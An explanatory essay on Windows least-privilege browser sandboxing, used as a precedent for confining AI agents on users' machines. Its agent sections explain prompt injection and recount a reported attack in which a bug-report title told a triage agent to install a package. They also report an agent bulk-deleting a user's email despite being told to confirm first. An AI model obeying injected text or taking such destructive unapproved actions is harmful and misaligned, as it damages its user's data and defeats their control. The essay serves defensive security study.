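# Least-privilege browser sandboxing as a precedent for restricting AI agents on a user's machine

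## Why a browser could do whatever its user could

Least privilege is the computer security principle that a program should have only the permissions it needs. One way to apply it is a sandbox, an execution environment in which the operating system limits what a program, and every program it starts, can access. The web browser was an early test of both ideas on personal computers. In the first half of the 2000s, Microsoft's Internet Explorer 6 ran with all of its user's permissions, so an attacker who took over the browser gained them too. Small Windows utilities such as DropMyRights, and later the browsers themselves, addressed this by running the exposed program with fewer permissions.

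AI agents now start from much the same position. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools it can use to act, such as a command line, files or a browser. Many people run one on their own computer under their own account. Some developers already confine agents with older operating-system features, as OpenAI does on Windows with its coding agent Codex. Whether browser sandboxing suits an agent depends in part on how Windows controls what a program may do.

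### Tokens and access checks

Windows makes that decision by identity. A running program is a process, and each process acts for a principal, an identity such as a user account to which the system grants or refuses access. An access token links the process to its principal. When someone logs in, Windows checks the password against a security database and, if it matches, creates a token for the session. According to Microsoft's *Access tokens*, the token contains security identifiers (SIDs) for the user's account, the user's groups and the login session, along with a list of privileges. Windows uses SIDs to name users, groups and sessions in permissions. Privileges cover abilities that do not belong to a particular object. *A Black-Box Tracing Technique to Identify Causes of Least-Privilege Incompatibilities* (Chen, Dunagan and colleagues, 2005) gives the examples of changing the system clock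 and shutting down the machine.

The token is a snapshot taken at login. If an administrator adds a user to a group during a session, the token doesn't reflect the change until the user logs off and on again, as Microsoft's *How Access Tokens Work* explains.

Every process that runs on the user's behalf carries a copy of the user's token. The desktop that appears after login is one such process. When the user double-clicks the browser's icon, the desktop process starts the browser, which receives the same identity, groups and privileges. If the browser then starts a media player, the media player receives them too. A secure-coding page from the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University shows this with a few lines of C that open Notepad. The code doesn't specify any rights, so Notepad gets the privileges of its parent. SEI treats this default as a hazard because an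 attacker who cannot break into the parent may be able to break into the child.

The token comes into use when a process tries to open something. Files, entries in the registry (the Windows database of settings) and many other objects carry an access control list, or ACL, which sets out which SIDs may do what with the object. Microsoft's *Interaction between threads and securable objects* describes the access check as a comparison between the token and the security information attached to the object. The procedure in Microsoft's *How AccessCheck Works* is short. Windows reads the entries of the list in order and stops as soon as one of these things happens:

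- an entry denies a requested right to a SID in the token, and Windows refuses access;
- the entries read so far have together allowed every requested right, and Windows grants access;
- the list runs out while some requested right still has no entry allowing it, and Windows refuses access.

Any process can access an object that has no list. In Microsoft's example, the first entry in a list denies access to one user, the second allows writing, and the third allows reading and execution. When a process running for the denied user requests access, Windows refuses it at the first entry and doesn't read the rest. A process running for another user is unaffected by the denial and gets its rights from the other two entries. If the entries were in a different order, Windows might grant the first process access.

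This check uses only the token, the list and the requested rights, none of which records why the request was made. If a user may delete a folder of photographs, the check allows the deletion whether the user presses the delete key or code from a web page, running inside the user's browser, requests it.

### Internet Explorer 6 on Windows XP

The harm a program can do with an inherited token depends on what the token contains, and on Windows XP it usually contained membership of the Administrators group. Microsoft's Jenni Merrifield wrote in *Using a Least-Privileged User Account* that almost all Windows users did their daily work from an administrator account, partly because XP made new accounts administrators by default. Limited accounts were available, but many programs did not work properly in them. Chen and colleagues found a Microsoft support article that listed 188 programs needing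 administrator rights, and their own examples ranged from a Bob the Builder children's game to the tax program TurboTax. Without those rights, such programs often failed with misleading error messages. Some checked the token for the Administrators SID and stopped if it was missing. Michael Howard, a security manager at Microsoft, also said in eWeek's *Users Overlook XP's Non-Admin Security* that most users did not know they could set up a limited account.

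Traces of office work suggest that programs used little of this authority. Chen and colleagues modified the Windows XP kernel to record security checks, then took three two-hour traces on one of their own machines. Each trace held between 315,000 and 423,000 checks against the user's token. Only 2,049 to 2,717 of these, less than 1 percent, succeeded only because the user was an administrator. One machine in a research laboratory is a small sample, however, and a single refused check can stop a program from working.

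The gap between the privileges a program needed and those it had was wider for browsers than for most programs. Microsoft's Alex Heaton observed in *Applying the Principle of Least Privilege to Windows Vista* that Internet Explorer spent most of its time fetching and displaying pages as the user clicked links, which takes very few system privileges. Yet browsers of the period ran with all the privileges of the logged-on user, so malicious code that exploited a flaw in the browser could do anything the user could, without the user noticing.

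The browser was also a program built to process files from strangers. Wang, Beck and colleagues, in *Automated Web Patrol with Strider HoneyMonkeys* (2006), reproduce a page from a real attack site that tried three browser flaws in turn. If any attempt succeeded, the computer downloaded and ran a small program designed to fetch more malicious software. A program that a hijacked browser starts this way inherits the browser's token, as any ordinary child process does. Heaton noted that on an administrator's account, that token was enough to open ports in the firewall, create more administrator accounts and install a rootkit, which is software that hides an intruder from the rest of the system.

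From Windows 2000 onward, a program could avoid some of this by starting a child process with a reduced copy of its token. Microsoft used web pages from untrusted sites as the example in its documentation, but noted that Internet Explorer 5 and earlier did not use the feature.

### How common hostile pages were

In 2005, two research groups measured the danger by having Internet Explorer 6 browse the web inside virtual machines (simulated computers that researchers can throw away and restore).

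Wang and colleagues, at Microsoft Research, wrote "monkey" programs that opened a page and waited about two minutes without clicking anything. Since no one had agreed to install software, any new executable file or registry entry outside the folders the browser normally used was a sign of a successful attack. The method needed no prior knowledge of an attack, so it could catch new ones. The group collected 16,190 suspicious addresses, from sources such as lists of known spyware sites, and found that 207 of them (1.28 percent) attacked an unpatched machine. It then tested the million addresses that users of a search engine clicked most often and found 710 attacking pages (0.071 percent), including 11 among the 10,000 most popular. The largest attacker in the popular list operated behind 75 sites, mostly about celebrities, song lyrics, wallpapers, video-game cheats and wrestling.

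In *A Crawler-based Study of Spyware on the Web* (2006), Moshchuk, Bragin and colleagues at the University of Washington examined pages in batches of 45,000. When their system detected a sign of possible infection, such as a new process or a changed system setting, it ran a commercial spyware scanner over the virtual machine. They tested each page twice, once with the browser accepting every security prompt, as a careless user might, and once with it refusing them all. An infection in the second configuration meant that the page had bypassed the browser's defenses.

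| Pages tested by Moshchuk and colleagues | Infected when prompts accepted | Infected when prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| May 2005 | 2,675 (5.9%) | 690 (1.5%) |
| October 2005, same addresses | 1,548 (3.4%) | 37 (0.1%) |
| October 2005, new addresses | 186 (0.4%) | 92 (0.2%) |

These rates depend heavily on the type of site. In May, when the researchers accepted prompts, 29 percent of the pages on sites offering pirated software infected the machine, while no pages on news or children's sites did. The sample came from chosen categories and from Google's rankings, and Moshchuk and colleagues warned that they could not show that it represented what people browse. They also used Windows XP with neither of its major updates installed, because most existing attacks targeted old flaws. They offered several possible causes for the decline between May and October, including wider use of anti-spyware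 tools, automatic updates and lawsuits against spyware distributors.

Updates protected a browser only against flaws that Microsoft had already patched. Wang and colleagues followed redirections from their 207 attacking addresses and built up a list of 752. In May and June 2005, 204 of them could infect an unpatched copy of Windows XP Service Pack 2, 17 could infect a partly patched one, and none could infect a fully patched one. Then in early July the monitoring system detected a page exploiting a flaw for which Microsoft had no patch, and within five days 26 of the 752 addresses had switched to the new attack. An intruder who used such a flaw still received the user's whole token, so installing updates did not remove the need to limit the browser's rights.

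Both groups' results show that an ordinary person could expect to encounter hostile pages while browsing, including on popular sites. Neither group varied the account's rights, so the results do not measure how many infections a weaker token would have prevented.

### The principle of least privilege

The case for limiting a program before anyone has found its flaws is much older than the web. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder observed that "no one knows how to build a system without flaws" and proposed eight design principles to make flaws fewer and less serious. One of these, least privilege, is that every program and user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job".

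The principle of least privilege limits the damage from an accident or error. It also reduces the ways privileged programs can interact, which makes misuse of a privilege less likely. If a privilege is misused, there are fewer programs to investigate. Under a companion principle, fail-safe defaults, a system should start from no access and list what it permits, because an omission from that list quickly shows up as a refusal, whereas an omission from a list of prohibitions may go unnoticed.

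Windows XP departed from least privilege in two ways. The user held more rights than daily work required, which a limited account would have fixed. The browser also held all of the user's rights, and it would still have done so under a limited account. A hijacked browser in a limited account could no longer install a rootkit, but it could still read the user's letters and delete the photographs, because the ACLs on those files allow the user's SID to do both. Saltzer and Schroeder's wording covers programs as well as people, and its application to programs is what matters for agents.

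### An agent in the user's session

An agent consists of a language model and a harness. The model produces text and often runs on a company's servers rather than the user's computer. The harness is an ordinary program that carries out the model's tool calls. It sends the model the user's request and a description of the available tools. The model returns text that specifies a tool and how to use it, for example a command to run a project's tests. The harness executes the command, sends the output back to the model, and repeats the cycle until the task is finished.

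On Windows, an agent runs only as its harness and the processes the harness starts. When a user launches the harness from the desktop or a command window, it receives a copy of the session's token, as any other program would. The harness starts a command shell, the shell starts the test program, and each receives the same copy. *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, by NVIDIA's AI red team (staff who attack systems to test them), describes coding agents as running command-line tools with the user's permissions and entitlements. On a developer's machine, these can give the tools access to passwords and access keys stored in files or in the session's settings, whether or not the task requires them.

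OpenClaw, an open-source agent released in November 2025, is a current example. It runs on the user's computer and can act without being asked. *How AI Assistants are Moving the Security Goalposts* (Krebs on Security, 2026) reported that OpenClaw manages email and calendars, runs programs, browses the web and connects to chat services, and that it is most useful with complete access to its user's digital life. James Wilson, a technology editor quoted in the article, said he would not use such agents without first isolating them, for instance in a virtual machine, but thought that a lot of people simply started them on a laptop.

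An agent can cause harm even with no attacker involved. In February 2026, OpenClaw began bulk-deleting the email of Summer Yue, a director of safety and alignment at Meta, even though Yue had told it to confirm before acting. Yue could not stop it by phone and had to run to the computer. The instruction to the model did not change the harness's permissions. The computer was a Mac, which has no Windows tokens, but Unix-derived systems attach user and group identities to each process, with a similar result.

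Prompt injection is the agent's counterpart to a malicious web page. An attacker places text in material the agent reads, or passes it to the agent through its user, and the text makes the agent follow the attacker's instructions. This works because the model receives its user's request and the contents of a web page or file both as text, and does not reliably distinguish between them. NVIDIA lists code repositories, proposed changes to code, project histories and the instruction files that coding agents read when they start among the places where such text can appear.

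An attack in January 2026 shows how text can lead an AI agent to act. The makers of Cline, an AI coding assistant, had set up an agent to sort bug reports that the public filed on GitHub, a site for sharing code. According to Krebs on Security, an attacker filed one whose title resembled a performance report but contained an instruction to install a particular package. After exploiting several other weaknesses, the attacker got a malicious package into an official Cline release. As a result, OpenClaw was installed with full system access on thousands of machines without their owners' consent.

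Agents resemble the browser only partly here. An attack on Internet Explorer needed a programming error, and patching that error stopped every page that relied on it. Prompt injection exploits the agent's intended ability to read text and act on it, so the agent's developers have no single defect to repair. Limits on the process are therefore more important for agents than they were for a well-patched browser.

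NVIDIA argues that the operating system has to enforce limits on coding agents, because these agents write and run new programs as part of their normal work. A harness can inspect a command before starting it, but it cannot monitor what the resulting process does next, and attackers use approved tools to reach forbidden ones. Every process descended from the harness normally inherits the user's full authority, but if the harness runs with a reduced access token, its descendants inherit that token instead.

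### Four conditions for cutting a program's rights

Internet Explorer 6 was unusually well suited to least-privilege sandboxing, and the reasons can be used to test whether other programs are too. The conditions below are generalized from its case and are not an established standard in computer security.

1. **The program inherits more than it needs.** Without a surplus there is nothing to remove. The browser on an XP administrator's account had an enormous one.
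2. **The program handles hostile input.** Reducing rights costs effort and breaks some software, as the 188 incompatible programs showed. Protection against accidents may justify that cost by itself, but the case is much stronger when strangers can feed the program whatever they like.
3. **Its job needs only a small share of those rights.** An attacker who takes over the program gets whatever the reduction leaves behind. For displaying web pages that could be little more than a folder of temporary files and a list of favorites. If a job requires nearly everything the user can reach, removing the remainder gains little.
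4. **Someone can state that share in advance, in terms the system can enforce.** Windows enforces rules about SIDs, privileges and objects. "May write to this folder" is such a rule; "may open whatever turns out to be relevant" is not. Saltzer and Schroeder noted that fixed permissions are relatively easy to design, and that systems become much more complex when running programs need to request changes to them.

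Like a browser, an agent running in its user's session inherits much of the user's access and reads text from strangers. But how much of that access it needs varies with the task. An agent that reformats the files in one folder needs little beyond that folder. One that prepares a tax return may need several years of documents, a mail account and a bank's website, and the user and developer may not know which documents it needs until the work is under way.

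## Restricted tokens and what DropMyRights took away

DropMyRights removed a program's authority over the machine as a whole, which a browser rarely uses. By default it did not restrict access to the user's own files, so it did not have to predict which documents a program would need. Michael Howard released it in *Browsing the Web and Reading E-mail Safely as an Administrator* (2004) for people who had some reason to log in as administrators. Howard was one of them, because installing each day's new build of Windows on an office computer required administrator rights. Howard did not browse or read email as an administrator on that machine, and advised anyone who could use a limited account to use one.

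### How the tool started a browser

DropMyRights took the path of a program and, optionally, a letter for one of three levels of restriction. The levels belonged to SAFER, another name for the Software Restriction Policies in Windows XP and Windows Server 2003. The tool did its work in three steps:

1. It selected a SAFER level. If the user gave no letter, this was "normal user".
2. It called a Windows function that computes a restricted token for the chosen level. A restricted token is a copy of an access token with less authority. According to Microsoft's *SaferComputeTokenFromLevel function (winsafer.h)*, a program that doesn't supply a token gets a restricted copy of its own. DropMyRights supplied none, so Windows started from the full token that the tool had inherited from the administrator's desktop.
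3. It started the browser with the restricted token.

Starting a process with a different token normally requires a privilege that only system code and services hold. Microsoft's *Restricted Tokens* describes an exception that lets any program start a child process with a restricted version of its own token.

DropMyRights then exited, but the restriction stayed in force. Swift, Brundrett and colleagues, in *Improving the Granularity of Access Control for Windows 2000*, explain that a running process cannot exchange its token for another and can only switch on or off the privileges the token already holds. Any program the browser started inherited the same restricted token.

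The browser also still ran under the user's own account. Windows XP's Runas command could already start a program under a second, weaker account, but that caused other problems. *Secure Your Desktops Using SRPs' Hidden Security Levels* (Smith, 2008) gives the example of an administrator who runs Internet Explorer under a colleague's limited account and tries to save a download to a shared network folder. The download fails because the colleague has no access to the folder. A restricted token doesn't require a second account, so there are no permissions to arrange for one.

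### Three ways to reduce a token

Swift and colleagues designed restricted tokens at Microsoft because the older Windows NT protected users from one another but not from their own programs. They considered intercepting each request a program makes to the operating system and checking its details, as the research systems Janus and Tron did. But Windows 2000 had more than two hundred kinds of request and already protected its internal objects with ACLs and privileges, so they extended the existing access check instead. One of their goals was to ensure that untrusted code never had more access than the user running it.

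The simplest way to restrict a token is to remove privileges. This has to accompany any change to the SIDs, because some privileges override ACLs. A process with the backup privilege can read any file, and one with the take-ownership privilege can make itself the owner of an object and then rewrite the object's ACL. Removing the Administrators group would achieve little if the token kept these privileges.

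Another reduction makes a group SID deny-only. Windows then ignores ACL entries that allow the group access but still obeys entries that deny it access. Deleting the SID instead could give the process more access. For example, if a file's ACL denies access to Administrators and then allows everyone to read, an administrator's process cannot open the file. If the SID were deleted from the process's token, the denial would no longer match and the process could read the file, which would break the designers' rule. Microsoft's *SID Attributes in an Access Token* specifies that a process cannot turn a deny-only SID back on.

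The most powerful reduction adds a list of restricting SIDs, which stand for the program rather than its user. Windows then runs the access check twice, once with the ordinary SIDs in the token and once with the restricting SIDs alone, and grants the request only if both checks succeed. If *R*(*S*) is the set of rights that an object's ACL allows to a set of SIDs *S*, *T* is the set of ordinary SIDs and *Q* is the restricting list, the process can obtain at most

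*R*(*T*) ∩ *R*(*Q*).

Swift and colleagues illustrate this with a small downloaded program that displays share prices for a user called Jane. Jane belongs to the Service Operators group, which the program's token marks as deny-only. The restricting list contains a SID invented for the program, StockTicker.

| Entries in the object's ACL | Check with Jane's SIDs | Check with restricting SIDs | Result |
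|---|---|---|---|
| Jane: read, write, execute; StockTicker: read | Read, write, execute | Read | Read |
| Service Operators: read, write, execute; StockTicker: read | Nothing | Read | Nothing |
| Jane: read, write, execute | Read, write, execute | Nothing | Nothing |

A user can use this method to confine a program to a single file by inventing a SID, adding it to that file's ACL and putting it on the program's restricting list. The program then fails the second check for every other file, since no other ACL contains the new SID.

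Microsoft shipped only part of the design. It dropped a set of standard SIDs for broad resources such as the network and the screen, and a trusted service that would have checked the destination before opening network connections for restricted programs. It also dropped a policy that chose a program's restrictions based on the website it came from. It kept one general SID, RESTRICTED, which marks any process with a restricting list. Swift and colleagues acknowledged that Windows 2000 could enforce limits on a program but could not describe which resources the program required. Such a description is the last of the four conditions for cutting a program's rights.

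The function that creates restricted tokens also departs from Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults. Its caller lists the groups to disable, and any group not on the list stays enabled. Microsoft's *Practical Windows Sandboxing Part 1* calls this backwards and recommends that programmers list the few groups they want to keep and compute which ones to disable. The same applies to privileges, because a later version of Windows may introduce some that an old list of removals doesn't cover.

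### The three levels compared

Howard printed the contents of an administrator's token before and after each SAFER level. The normal level made the largest change, removing 19 of the 20 privileges. The remaining privilege lets a process reach a file through folders it has no permission to open, and many ordinary operations fail without it.

| | Original token | Normal | Constrained | Untrusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
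| Privileges | 20 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Administrators SID | Enabled | Deny-only | Deny-only | Deny-only |
| Restricting SIDs | None | None | RESTRICTED, Everyone, Users, Authenticated Users, INTERACTIVE, Domain Users, LOCAL | RESTRICTED, Everyone, Users, Authenticated Users, INTERACTIVE |

All the restricting SIDs except RESTRICTED are broad groups. INTERACTIVE, for example, covers anyone logged in at the machine itself. Windows lets members of Users run installed programs, so even an untrusted browser could start.

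Two requests show how the levels differ. In the first, a hijacked browser tries to write a file to the Windows system folder. Suppose for simplicity that the folder's ACL allows Administrators to do anything and Users only to read and execute.

- **Original token:** the entry for Administrators matches, and Windows allows the write.
- **Normal:** Windows ignores the entry for Administrators because the SID is deny-only. The entry for Users doesn't include writing, so the list runs out and Windows refuses.
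- **Constrained and untrusted:** the request fails for the same reason. It would fail even if the Administrators SID were still enabled, since neither restricting list contains that SID and the second check would find no entry that allows writing.

In the second, the browser tries to open a letter whose ACL has a single entry, which gives the user full control.

- **Original token:** the user's SID matches, and Windows allows the request.
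- **Normal:** nothing changes. The user's SID is still enabled and there is no second check, so the browser can read, alter or delete the letter.
- **Constrained and untrusted:** the first check succeeds, but the second finds no entry for any restricting SID, and Windows refuses.

This last result depends on the user's own SID being absent from the restricting lists, and the observed behavior shows that it was. *Browsing the Web and Reading E-mail Safely as an Administrator, Part 2* (Howard, 2005) reported that programs at the two stricter levels could not open the user's profile folder, which holds My Documents. If the user's SID had been on the restricting list, both checks would have matched the same entry and the folder would have stayed open. Howard's tables don't show the SID on the restricting lists either, but that is weak evidence on its own because they also omit it from the ordinary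 part of the token, where Windows always puts it.

The stricter levels therefore protected personal files only if their ACLs didn't also grant access to broad groups such as Everyone. If the letter's ACL had also allowed Everyone to read it, a constrained browser could have read it too. In a similar example from Microsoft's sandboxing article, part of a user's profile grants full control to the user and read access to RESTRICTED. A restricted process gets only the access that both entries allow, so it can read that part of the profile but not change it.

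### What the Bagle worm could no longer do

Howard's example of an attack that depended on administrator rights was a variant of Bagle, an email worm. Like prompt injection, it exploited no programming error, and relied instead on people running it themselves. According to Howard, these actions of the worm all fail if the person running the email program is not an administrator:

- creating files in the system folder;
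- downloading further files and writing them there;
- ending various running processes;
- turning off the Windows firewall;
- deleting values from the part of the registry that applies to the whole machine.

F-Secure's *Email-Worm:W32/Bagle.AT* describes other things the worm did that are missing from Howard's list. It searched the hard drive for email addresses, mailed itself to them and copied itself into file-sharing folders. It also opened a backdoor through which its author could run programs. Searching the user's documents for addresses requires only the user's own SID, which DropMyRights leaves enabled by default.

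Trend Micro's *WORM_BAGLE.GM*, which lists Howard's variant among the worm's other names, describes how it survived a restart. The worm added an entry to the user's own branch of the registry, which even a limited user can change, but the entry pointed to a copy of the worm in the system folder. Without administrator rights, the worm could not have made that copy, and the entry would have started nothing. An author who expected limited accounts could have stored the copy among the user's files instead.

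DropMyRights worked best against attackers who assumed that every user was an administrator. That assumption was usually safe on Windows XP in 2004, and many attackers still made it five years later. Stevens (2009) recommended restricted tokens on XP for Adobe Acrobat and Microsoft Office, because exploit code that tried to plant a trojan in the system folder would fail. Stevens excluded targeted attacks from this advice.

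### What stayed within reach

At DropMyRights' default level, a hijacked browser could still read and change the user's files, as it could in a limited account. Microsoft's *PsExec, User Account Control and Security Boundaries* makes the same point about PsExec, a Microsoft utility that also removed the Administrators group and its privileges from a program's token.

The browser could also try to recover the rights it had lost. Other programs on the desktop still ran under the same account with the administrator's full token. Microsoft's sandboxing article warns that a process with the user's SID enabled has enough rights to open one of these programs and use it to regain the original token. The article calls this kind of restricted token a "speed bump" and says that only restricting SIDs remove the user's identity from the access check.

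Programs on the same Windows desktop can send one another messages, including simulated keystrokes. Russinovich (2006), in *Running as Limited User*, cautioned that sophisticated malware might also use these to control a more privileged program. Because of this risk, Microsoft's documentation advises developers to put a restricted program on a separate desktop. DropMyRights specified no desktop, so the browser shared the user's. Windows Vista later reduced this risk with integrity levels, trust labels that stop a process from writing to objects with a higher label.

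An attacker could also wait for the user's next login. A reader of Howard's blog asked whether a hostile program could gain administrator rights this way by placing a shortcut in the user's startup folder. The normal level does not prevent this. The folder belongs to the user, so the restricted browser can write to it, and the desktop starts whatever is there with the full token at login. Swift and colleagues had noted the general problem that a rogue mail program in a restricted process can save a file that does its damage when an unrestricted program opens it later.

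Another reader, Keith Brown, raised luring attacks, in which restricted code gets a more privileged program to act for it. Howard replied that SAFER does nothing to prevent them, though it may reduce the damage.

### What the stricter levels broke

The constrained and untrusted levels blocked access to the user's files, but they also broke many programs, and Howard's readers reported that the failures were hard to debug. A program at these levels lost access to the profile folder and could read but not change the user's branch of the registry. Some cryptographic functions also stopped working, including the ones browsers use to connect to secure websites such as a bank's.

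Windows XP offered similar restrictions through a checkbox in its "Run As" window, labelled as protection against unauthorized program activity. Microsoft's *Running restricted* reports that with the box checked, Outlook Express, an email program that kept all its data in the profile folder, didn't start. Internet Explorer worked fairly well, but it could not open secure sites, its toolbars moved or vanished, and the command to open a link in a new window did nothing. Most programs of the time had probably never been denied write access to their user's own folders, and they handled it badly.

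Howard recommended using the normal level for most things and the constrained level for sites that might be hostile. He browsed pages full of exploit code this way. But users had to recognize a dangerous site beforehand to choose the right level, and Wang and colleagues found attack pages among popular sites, which shows how unreliable that judgment could be.

Programs built for a restricting list fared better. Microsoft used such a list in MOICE, a tool that converts Office documents in isolation. The list held Everyone, Users, RESTRICTED and the SID of the login session, so the converter had no access to the user's files and could write to few places on the disk. Windows gives each new process an ACL based on a default ACL in its token, and the usual default listed no SID that could pass both checks. The converter's process therefore had no access to itself and crashed at startup. Microsoft's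 developers fixed this with a new default ACL that included the session's SID. They concluded that a program must be written with its sandbox in mind, and that SAFER had failed partly because it tried to confine general-purpose programs on the same desktop as everything else.

### From a shortcut to a policy

DropMyRights restricted only the browsers it launched. To use it, a person created a shortcut that ran DropMyRights with Internet Explorer's path as an argument, and Howard suggested adding "(Safer)" to the shortcut's name. In 2009, a reader of Ask Leo, a computer help site, pointed out that a browser opened by another program seemed to escape its restrictions. In a comment on Microsoft's *Update on DropMyRights* (2007), one user recalled getting around it on purpose. When a technician could not install a cable company's browser add-on, the user typed the browser's name into the Windows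 "Run" box and got a copy with full rights.

Howard's January 2005 sequel showed how to make Windows apply the restriction automatically. An administrator could assign a SAFER level to a program's path, and Windows applied that level whenever the program started, whether from a shortcut, a saved link or an email. The settings window displayed only two levels, one that blocked a program and one that left it unrestricted. A small registry change revealed a third, "Basic User", which was the normal level under another name. Howard also wrote a utility, SetSAFER, that read a list of programs from a file and created the rules for them. Howard and others at Microsoft had tested Internet Explorer, Office 2003, Outlook Express, two messaging programs and Windows Media Player at the Basic User level.

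A path-based rule covered only the original folder, so if someone copied Internet Explorer's program file to the desktop, the copy ran with full rights. Howard mentioned this as both a limitation and a convenient way to start the browser with administrator rights when needed. A new rule also didn't affect programs that were already running. According to a comment on Howard's blog, the desktop process kept using the old rules until it restarted, because each process stored its own copy of the policy.

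With the policy, users no longer had to remember to use the shortcut, but it produced the same token, with the user's SID enabled and no second access check. Howard ended the sequel by repeating that this approach was no replacement for a limited account.

### The same reductions around an agent

The normal level would do much less for an AI agent today than it did for a browser on Windows XP. Since Vista, Windows has run most programs without administrator rights even when the user is an administrator, which is why Howard wrote in 2007 that Vista users did not need DropMyRights. An agent started from an ordinary desktop usually lacks those rights already. It can still access the user's documents, saved passwords and source code, and the normal level does not restrict that access.

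The constrained level would protect those files by making them unavailable to the agent, including the ones the user wants it to work on. Swift and colleagues' StockTicker example suggests a middle course. A developer could invent a SID for the agent, add it to the ACL of one project folder and put it on the restricting list of the agent's token. The agent's harness and every command it runs could then change that folder but not the user's other files, except those whose ACLs grant access to another SID on the list. Windows also offers write-restricted tokens, which apply the second check only to writing and leave read access unchanged.

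Someone still has to choose the folder before the agent starts, which is reasonable for a coding project but much harder for a tax return. Polaris, a research system for Windows XP, instead based access on the files the user opened.

Swift and colleagues also left open how to restrict a process that runs code from several sources. Limiting it to the rights that all of the sources share may leave it unable to do its job, but granting it every right that any of them has gives the least trusted source the largest gain. An agent that follows its user's request while reading a stranger's web page raises much the same problem. A token cannot solve it because the result of the access check doesn't depend on the reason for a request.

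## How later browsers moved risky work into processes with few rights

All the code in a process normally shares one access token. DropMyRights could therefore apply only one set of rights to everything Internet Explorer did, from decoding an untrusted image to saving a file the user wanted. Its normal level left the user's documents exposed, and its constrained level stopped secure websites from working.

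Browser makers avoided this choice by splitting the program and moving the code most exposed to attack into a process with few rights. A more trusted process, the broker, kept the user's authority and performed selected actions for the restricted one. Microsoft took a first step with Internet Explorer 7, and Google went much further with Chrome in 2008.

### Protected Mode in Internet Explorer 7

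Microsoft (2017) describes Protected Mode, which Internet Explorer 7 introduced in 2007, as the first sandbox in a web browser. It worked only on Windows Vista because it relied on integrity levels, the trust labels that Vista added to the access check.

In Windows, every process has an integrity level in its access token, and files, registry keys and other objects can have one too. The main levels are low, medium, high and system. Programs opened from the Start menu run at medium, programs with administrator rights run at high, and an object without an integrity level counts as medium. When a process tries to write to an object, Windows compares their levels before it reads the object's access control list (ACL). If the object's level is higher, Windows blocks the write, even if the ACL gives the user full control. These rules come from a Microsoft developer article that Digital Detective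 reposted.

Integrity levels let Windows treat two programs differently even when they run for the same user. Restricting SIDs can too, but someone has to add a SID to the ACL of each file the program may use. Integrity levels protected the user's existing files without this preparation, because Windows already treated those files as medium integrity.

Protected Mode ran the browser at low integrity. The browser could write to its cache, cookies, history and a few other locations labeled low integrity, but it could not change files in the user's documents folder. Any program it started also ran at low integrity by default, and any file it created received a low-integrity label.

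This closed several routes of attack that DropMyRights had left open. Friedman noted in *Protected Mode in Vista IE7* that hostile code in the browser could no longer put files in the user's Startup folder. Windows also blocked potentially harmful window messages from the browser to programs at higher integrity levels, which made those programs harder to control with simulated keystrokes. According to Microsoft's *How the Integrity Mechanism Is Implemented in Windows Vista*, a process cannot read or alter the memory of one at a higher level, so a hijacked browser could not break into another program on the desktop to regain the user's ordinary token.

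People still needed to save downloads among their own files, and a broker running at medium did this for the browser. An add-on, a program that extends the browser, saved a file in three steps:

1. It wrote a temporary copy to a low-integrity folder.
2. It called a function that displayed a save dialog, in which the user chose a destination.
3. It called a second function, and the broker copied the temporary file to that destination.

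A separate broker with administrator rights installed ActiveX controls, a type of add-on that websites could supply, once the user had agreed.

Many older add-ons wrote directly to the user's folders instead of going through a broker. Microsoft added a compatibility layer that redirected some of these writes. If an add-on tried to add a line to an existing file, the layer copied the file to a low-integrity folder and changed only the copy. Some add-ons, including Flash, supplied their own brokers, and Internet Explorer asked the user for permission to start any that lacked the right registry setting. Microsoft's *Understanding the Protected Mode Elevation Dialog* says that most users did not know what a broker was. The dialog's "do not show" box worked only for users who clicked "Allow", so those who refused saw the dialog again.

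Protected Mode's largest gap was that the browser could still read the user's files. Microsoft's designers assumed that an attacker might control the browser and considered isolating it completely, but decided against this partly because people upload pictures to websites, which requires read access. The browser could also log in to other network services as the user. Collin Jackson, one of Chromium's designers, called Protected Mode "a good start" in Tom's Hardware's *Exclusive Interview* because it made malware harder to install, but pointed out that an attacker could still read everything. Since the browser also had internet access, an attacker who controlled it could send the user's tax return to a stranger without needing to change any files.

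### Chromium's renderer and browser process

Chromium, the open-source browser on which Google builds Chrome, was designed to protect files from being read as well as written. *The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser* (Barth, Jackson and Reis, 2008) describes two kinds of process. The renderer, which acts only for the web, interprets the page, runs its scripts and decodes its images. The browser process acts for the user and manages windows, cookies, saved passwords, downloads and network connections. Chromium starts roughly one renderer per tab.

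The designers put most of the code that interprets untrusted data in the renderer because this code is complex and had often contained flaws. This applies even to the code that decodes a website's small icon. The browser process downloads the icon and sends it to a renderer, which decodes it and returns a plain grid of pixels for the browser process to copy to the screen. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the image decoder therefore gains only the renderer's rights.

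The renderer has almost no rights. Chromium's *A new approach to browser security* (2008) explains that the browser removes every privilege from the renderer's token, disables its groups and adds a restricting list whose only entry is the null SID. Almost no ACL grants this SID any access, so *R*(*Q*), in the notation used earlier for restricted tokens, is empty for nearly every object. The renderer's maximum access to those objects, *R*(*T*) ∩ *R*(*Q*), is therefore also empty, whatever access the user has.

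Some resources, such as the screen and keyboard, have no ACL, so the token cannot protect them. Chromium puts the renderer in a job object, a Windows feature that applies limits to a group of processes. The job stops the renderer from using the clipboard, starting other programs or accessing windows outside the job. Chromium also runs the renderer on a separate, invisible desktop, where it cannot record the user's keystrokes or send messages to the user's other programs.

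A renderer that can open almost nothing still needs some resources to work. The browser process opens these and gives the renderer handles, which are references to open objects. Windows checks access when a process opens an object, so the renderer can use a handle to an object it could not have opened itself.

This protection had gaps. Drives in the older FAT32 format, including many USB sticks, have no ACLs, so a hijacked renderer could read and write their contents. Plug-ins such as Flash ran outside the sandbox with all of the user's rights because many would not work inside it.

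### How a file gets in and out

Suppose a user wants to attach a photograph to a message in a webmail site:

1. The user clicks the page's upload button, and the browser process displays a file picker.
2. The user selects the photograph. The browser process records that this renderer may upload this file.
3. The renderer requests the upload. The browser process finds the file on its list of permitted uploads and allows it.

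If an attacker takes over the renderer and requests the user's tax return instead, the browser process has no record of that file and refuses. Selecting the photograph also gives permission to upload it, so the user doesn't have to answer a separate security question. Barth and colleagues compare this to the "powerbox" in DarpaBrowser, an earlier research browser. Chromium gives the renderer access only to the file the user picks, whereas Protected Mode had given the browser access to every file so that the user could upload one.

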